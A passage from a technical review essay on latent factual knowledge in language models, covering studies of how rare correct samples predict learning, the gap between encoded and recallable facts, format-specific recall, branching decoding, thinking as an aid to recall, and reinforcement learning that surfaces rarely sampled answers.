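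The small answer spaces could also explain part of the advantage of weakly known facts after training. A question that is easy to guess is more likely to be classed as weakly known, and then more likely to be guessed correctly again. Ruling this out would require comparing weakly known and unknown facts within each type of question.

### Predicting what a model will learn

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested facts that are much harder to guess, the codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of 18,961 medical concepts. The code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the codes of 800 terms, 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one sample was correct. They then trained it on all 800 term-code pairs and recorded, for each term,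 the first pass through the data (epoch) after which its greedy answer was right.

| | At least one of 50 samples correct | No sample correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Learned within 20 epochs | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch | 9.7% of terms per epoch |

Terms with at least 10% correct samples also took fewer epochs on average (1.0) than terms with at least one correct sample but less than 10% (3.4).

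A term's popularity could explain both the correct samples and the fast learning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore adjusted for how often the term and its code appear in medical papers and how many diseases the catalogue links to the term. Averaged over training, a term with a correct sample was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned next as a similar term without one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), though the effect changed as training went on.

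They found an even larger difference with a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, which has 39,354 terms. They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on others left out of this training. Of 379 such terms that the model initially got wrong, 22 became correct at some point during the 20 epochs. After similar adjustments, terms with at least one correct sample were about 14 times as likely to become correct, though with so few cases the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43. A correct answer already ranked near the top needs only a small change in the weights to become first, so some of these cases may have come from random shifts during training.

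Uniform guessing cannot account for these results. Guessing uniformly among the 39,354 codes, with 50 draws per term, would be expected to produce the right code for about 0.5 terms out of 379, while the model produced it for about 40.

The model's guesses were probably not uniform, since some codes are far more common in text than others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not include a negative control, but they could add one with little extra work by shuffling the correct codes among the terms and counting how often their existing samples match the wrong term's code. If the model only favours common codes, the samples should match the shuffled list about as often as the real one.

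Rare correct samples can thus predict learning, at least when the answer is hard to guess. The evidence comes from one model and one type of fact, and learning a code differs from using it. The evidence also doesn't show whether other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, can make rare answers reliable.

### Testing a single answer

For a single fact, the useful measure is how much more often the model gives the right answer than it would by guessing. One can estimate the guessing rate by asking the same question about other subjects. Suppose the model calls Scott McGrew a journalist in 8 of 160 samples. If it also calls people with similar names journalists 5% of the time, guessing would produce 8 such samples on average. If it does so only 0.5% of the time, guessing would produce 8 or more in about two of every million sets of 160 samples.

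The subjects used for comparison should share whatever hints the question contains. If a writer has a Korean name, the model can guess from the name alone that the writer was born in Seoul, and comparing with writers who have French names would make that guess look like knowledge. It also helps to compare the right answer with wrong ones that are linked just as strongly to the subject, such as a city where the person worked but was not born. If the model gives both cities equally often, it has probably learned that the person is connected to them but not which one is the birthplace.

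In the toy model, the true answer, C C1, had a probability of 0.10, which alone is not enough to tell whether the model knows the answer or is guessing. If the model gives C C1 a probability of 0.10 for every subject of the same kind, it has learned nothing about this one. If it usually gives C C1 a probability of 0.001, the probability for this subject is a hundred times higher than usual, and the model has almost certainly learned something about the subject that greedy decoding would never show.

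## Whether missing facts are out of reach or need a different prompt

If a fact appears in none of a model's samples, the model may never have learned it, may have stored it in a way that never affects its text, or may produce it after a different prompt. Researchers can test the last possibility by changing the text that comes before the answer.

A correct answer to a new prompt is evidence that the model stored the fact only if a model without the fact would still fail on that prompt. Almost any model will write "Canberra" after a prompt that has just called Canberra the capital of Australia, and a model given three options will often pick the right one by luck.

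### Putting a fact back in its source

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, using ten questions for each fact. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. Two of the ten questions supplied the article up to just before Paterson's name, and the model had to either continue the text or answer a question about it. Four questions came without the article. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two asked the reverse, which band Paterson had formed. The other four were multiple-choice versions.

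Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the article, and known if it passes all four open questions without the article. They ran the questions without the article twice, once with thinking (text the model writes before its answer) and once without.

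| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, more than storage, now limits how accurate the leading models are.

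Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and its results on different questions are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all of four questions 66% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points even though the article makes no difference.

Real answers about one fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Only the direct questions ask for the same answer as the questions with the article, so the 17% of facts that GPT-5 failed on them is a better estimate of what it lost without the article than the 35% it failed under the full definition.

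The article excerpts, which averaged 116 words, may also have helped the models guess. Calderon and colleagues had a model screen out answers that the text gave away, such as the country after "based in Johannesburg", but they do not report a negative control, such as the same test on articles about events after the models' training. Gemma3-1B encoded 14 times as many facts as it knew, which could mean that it had stored many facts it could not use or that the excerpts often gave it enough information to guess.

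Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the best models, because they failed on so few facts when they had the article. GPT-5 failed to encode 4.7% of the facts and failed the direct questions on about another 16%. If it had stored none of the facts in these two groups, it would have had to guess nearly four in five of them from the excerpt and repeat the guess in most of its samples, which is hard to believe for answers like "Bobby Paterson".

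Verbatim memory is a better alternative explanation. Popular Wikipedia paragraphs probably appear many times in the training data, so a model may continue one as a memorized string of words, as GPT-Neo completed email addresses that it failed to produce when prompted with the owner's name. In that case the answer is in the weights and one prompt produces it, but a user would need the article's text to write that prompt.

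Less popular facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Older work usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage. That explanation still seems right for the small Gemma models, whose encoding rates differed much more between rare and popular facts.

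Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, but not when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link between the two names in both directions. That inference may be too strong, since picking the right option requires only some association between the names. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) makes a similar argument about small models that almost never write the right author of a book or founder of a company. When the true answer was scored against one random wrong answer, the true one scored higher at least 50% of the time in every category. Guessing between two options would also give 50%, so the lowest of these percentages are not evidence of knowledge.

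### The same fact in different formats

A database returns the same fact however the query is phrased, because every query reads the same entry. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way. They tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, across 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. They asked for each fact in six formats, including an unfinished sentence, an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement.

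If a model used the same stored facts for every question format, then once it could handle multiple-choice questions in general and name the capital of France when asked an open question, it should also pick Paris from a list. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact was still missing in the second format when it should have appeared. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

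When a model had first learned to produce a fact, the fact carried over to most other formats in 40 to 90% of cases, compared with a range of 3 to 42% when it had first learned to recognise the fact in a list or a statement. Some of this difference could arise even if all formats drew on a single store of facts, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

Elhelo and colleagues then searched for the parts of a model that each format depends on. For one fact in one format, they looked for a small set of components whose removal would stop the model from answering correctly while affecting little else. In OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy in the chosen format by 29 to 89% and in the other formats by at most 8%. The search favoured sets that had little effect on the other formats, so the result doesn't prove that a model stores a complete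 copy of each fact for each format. But it shows that a model can lose the ability to give a fact in one format and still give it in another, as one would expect if a different prompt is sometimes enough to recover a missing fact.

The researchers repeated the removals while letting the model reason before it answered. For questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the question's own format cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for reasoned ones. The model seems to reach the fact by several routes when it reasons, so removing the components for the question's own format does less damage than it does to direct answers, and removing those for another format does more.

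### Branching on the first token

Text that a model writes becomes part of the prompt for what it writes next, so a model can in effect change its own prompt. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, showed how much can depend on the first token. They asked the base model PaLM-2 Large whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. With greedy decoding, it answered that the year was odd. When they forced it to begin with its fourth most probable token and then decoded greedily, it correctly wrote "1964, an even year".

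Their method starts one continuation from each of the ten most probable first tokens. It then picks the text in which the model is most confident of its final answer, measured as

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)).

The greedy answer about Cage had a confidence of 0.117, while the two texts that mentioned 1964 had 0.949 and 0.978. On a set of such questions about celebrities, greedy decoding was right 57% of the time, little better than chance, and branching was right 95% of the time. Picking the most probable of the ten texts was right 55% of the time.

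Ordinary sampling rarely produced these texts, because the model put most of its first-token probability on openings that went straight to an answer. Mistral-7B solved 7.5% of school mathematics problems with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, 9.9% with greedy decoding, 12.9% with a vote among ten samples and 25.1% with branching.

In the Cage example, though, the model missed a conclusion that depended on Cage's birth year. It could easily recall the year but answered before writing it down. Branching is therefore better evidence about reasoning than about facts that a model cannot recall.

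### Thinking about a question that needs no reasoning

Naming the tenth king of Nepal takes no calculation, so it is not obvious that thinking first would help a model do it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) tested whether thinking helps with such questions, using three models whose thinking can be switched off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses. They drew 100 answers to each question with thinking and 100 without.

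Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gain often grew with k, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The gain does not seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the gain was no larger on those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

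To find out what did help, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. These are the shares of correct answers on a single draw:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, filler with no content produced most of the gain on the first draw. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the extra length mattered as well as the switch to thinking mode. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones, so filler gives it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit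 increased up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

Filler did not match real thinking at any k, so the content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, deleted any that stated the answer, and gave it the rest as context with thinking switched off. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had first wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given its own list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists worked considerably better than filler, even when the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

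This is a cleaner test than the one with Wikipedia articles, because the model wrote the helpful text itself. But it doesn't rule out guessing. A list of kings shows what names in the dynasty look like, which would help a model guess the next name, not just recall it. This objection applies less to the EntityQuestions results, since answers such as a spouse's name are hard to guess.

Calderon and colleagues also found evidence that thinking aids recall. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. Some of the recovered facts were probably close to the threshold and might have crossed it in a second run without thinking. But these models also gave the right answer more consistently when they thought, which more varied guesses would not explain. The larger Gemma3 models, which were not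 trained to think and reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to be right at least once in eight samples but less likely to be right in nearly all of them, as one would expect if reasoning mostly made their guesses more varied.

*Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested models' recall of numbers, which are harder to guess than names. The test was whether recent models could reproduce published properties of molecules to three figures. On the datasets that models commonly retrieved, the hit rate generally rose with the number of reasoning tokens. On the QM7 dataset, only a few models retrieved values, and only at high reasoning settings. Someone who tested those models at a lower setting could easily have concluded that they didn't know the values. The paper does not establish how reasoning helps.

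Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking texts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Thinking texts with a false fact still led to fewer right answers. Keeping only thinking texts that contained facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

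A model's usual reasoning is not necessarily the best kind for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered 45.2% of TriviaQA trivia questions without reasoning, 60.1% with its usual reasoning and 61.2% when the prompt also said "think step-by-step". The same cue did not help three of the four models with mathematics, on which developers train reasoning heavily. Ma and Hewitt infer that models reason less well about facts than they could, though the fourth model, GPT-5.2, also improved on mathematics.

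### Training a model to recall

If a model has trouble recalling facts it already knows, further training might help without teaching it any new ones. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The model's reasoning had not visibly improved, but it often reached the right answer sooner.

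Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed the reasoning altogether. They trained three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer at once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tested them on questions about other facts. A model-based filter removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose by about 27% on average in relative terms:

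| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9% | 30.2 → 46.4% | 23.5 → 31.4% | 5.4 → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9% | 22.8 → 36.9% | 21.1 → 27.5% | 3.6 → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9% | 21.4 → 34.1% | 17.0 → 22.3% | 4.2 → 3.9% |

The method, called GRPO, compares answers to the same question. The model writes five, and each gets a score of

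A = (r − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards),

where r is its own reward. If one of the five is correct, it scores +2 and the others −0.5, so the training pushes hard towards the rare success. If all five are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This probably explains the failure on SimpleQA. With a 4% chance of a correct answer on every question, 82% of the groups would contain no success, and the real share is probably higher because the successes cluster on a few easy questions.

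Some of the improvement may come from how the models word their answers. Yang and colleagues used another model as the judge, and compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before the training and only 5 of the 64 from after. The samples are small, but if these rates held throughout, clearer wording alone would raise the measured accuracy by about 15% in relative terms. That could account for much of the gain on TriviaQA but not for the gain on Natural Questions, which was more than 50% for every model.

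Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers is another useful comparison for reinforcement learning, since it should also teach a model what kind of answer a dataset expects. On Natural Questions, it slightly lowered Llama's accuracy, from 30.2% to 29.5%. On PopQA, it raised Llama's accuracy to 29.5%, most of the way to the 31.4% that reinforcement learning achieved. Learning the expected kind of answer could therefore explain most of the gain on PopQA, so the evidence for better recall comes mainly from Natural Questions.

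There, the trained models did as well with one or two draws as the original models did with 16 to 32. By 256 draws, the gap had mostly closed. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly moved correct answers from the tail of the distribution to the top and added few new ones.

Yang and colleagues also drew 128 samples per question from the original models and looked at the questions that greedy decoding had got wrong. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, the trained model gave it under greedy decoding about 52% of the time. If it had appeared in none, the trained model still gave it 6 to 13% of the time. They describe such facts as deeply suppressed rather than absent.

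Several of these answers may have been less hidden than that suggests. By the bound that Scholten and colleagues use, an answer missing from 128 draws could still have a probability of 2.3%. If the judge did not accept the model's usual wording of a correct answer, it could have marked that answer wrong in all 128 samples and accepted a clearer version later. A trained model will also sometimes guess right, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often a model without the facts would do so.

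Questions whose answers had appeared in none of the 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right produced only 31%. Such rare answers do come up during training, because the model draws 40 answers per question, five in each of eight passes through the data. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of never appearing in 128 draws and an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40, even if its probability never rises during training. When Yang and colleagues instead rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points, probably because the model earned too few rewards.

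### Why one gap widens and the other closes

More sampling often widened the gap between answers with and without thinking, but it closed most of the gap between models before and after reinforcement learning. The same arithmetic could explain both results. If a change raises an answer's probability from 5% to 50%, it adds 45 percentage points to the chance of getting the answer in a single draw, but less than one point to the chance of getting it at least once in 100 draws, because the answer would almost certainly have appeared anyway. If a change raises the probability from 0.01% to 2%, it adds two points for a single draw and 86 for 100 draws.

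Reinforcement learning without reasoning would tend to produce the first pattern, since it can reward only answers that the model already samples now and then. Thinking isn't limited in this way because it adds text before the answer, and an answer that is extremely unlikely straight after the question may be quite likely after a list of related facts. The results on the hardest questions fit this account, since thinking helped more on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions, while reinforcement learning achieved nothing on SimpleQA. The comparison is loose because the models in the thinking study were much stronger to begin with.

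The decoding rules may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, while Gekhman and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 for the Gemini models. If an answer falls outside the nucleus without thinking, more draws cannot produce it, and the curve levels off early. The text added by thinking may bring the answer into the nucleus. For Qwen3-32B, which gained the most, the threshold was 0.8 without thinking and 0.95 with it, so part of its gain could come from the looser threshold.

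Guessing would have the same effect. If a model produces a wider range of answers when it thinks, more of them will be right by luck as k grows, whereas reinforcement learning may make a model repeat the same answer. The thinking study also stopped at 100 draws, and its gap might have started to close with more.

An experiment could separate these explanations by sampling from one model's full distribution with and without thinking, both before and after reinforcement learning. Questions about invented people would serve as a negative control, to measure how far guessing alone raises each curve. Using teacher forcing to measure the probability of the true answer straight after each question would show whether the facts that thinking recovers were at first only rare or practically impossible to sample. It would be useful to include the facts that a probe ranked first but that never appeared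 in 1,000 samples.
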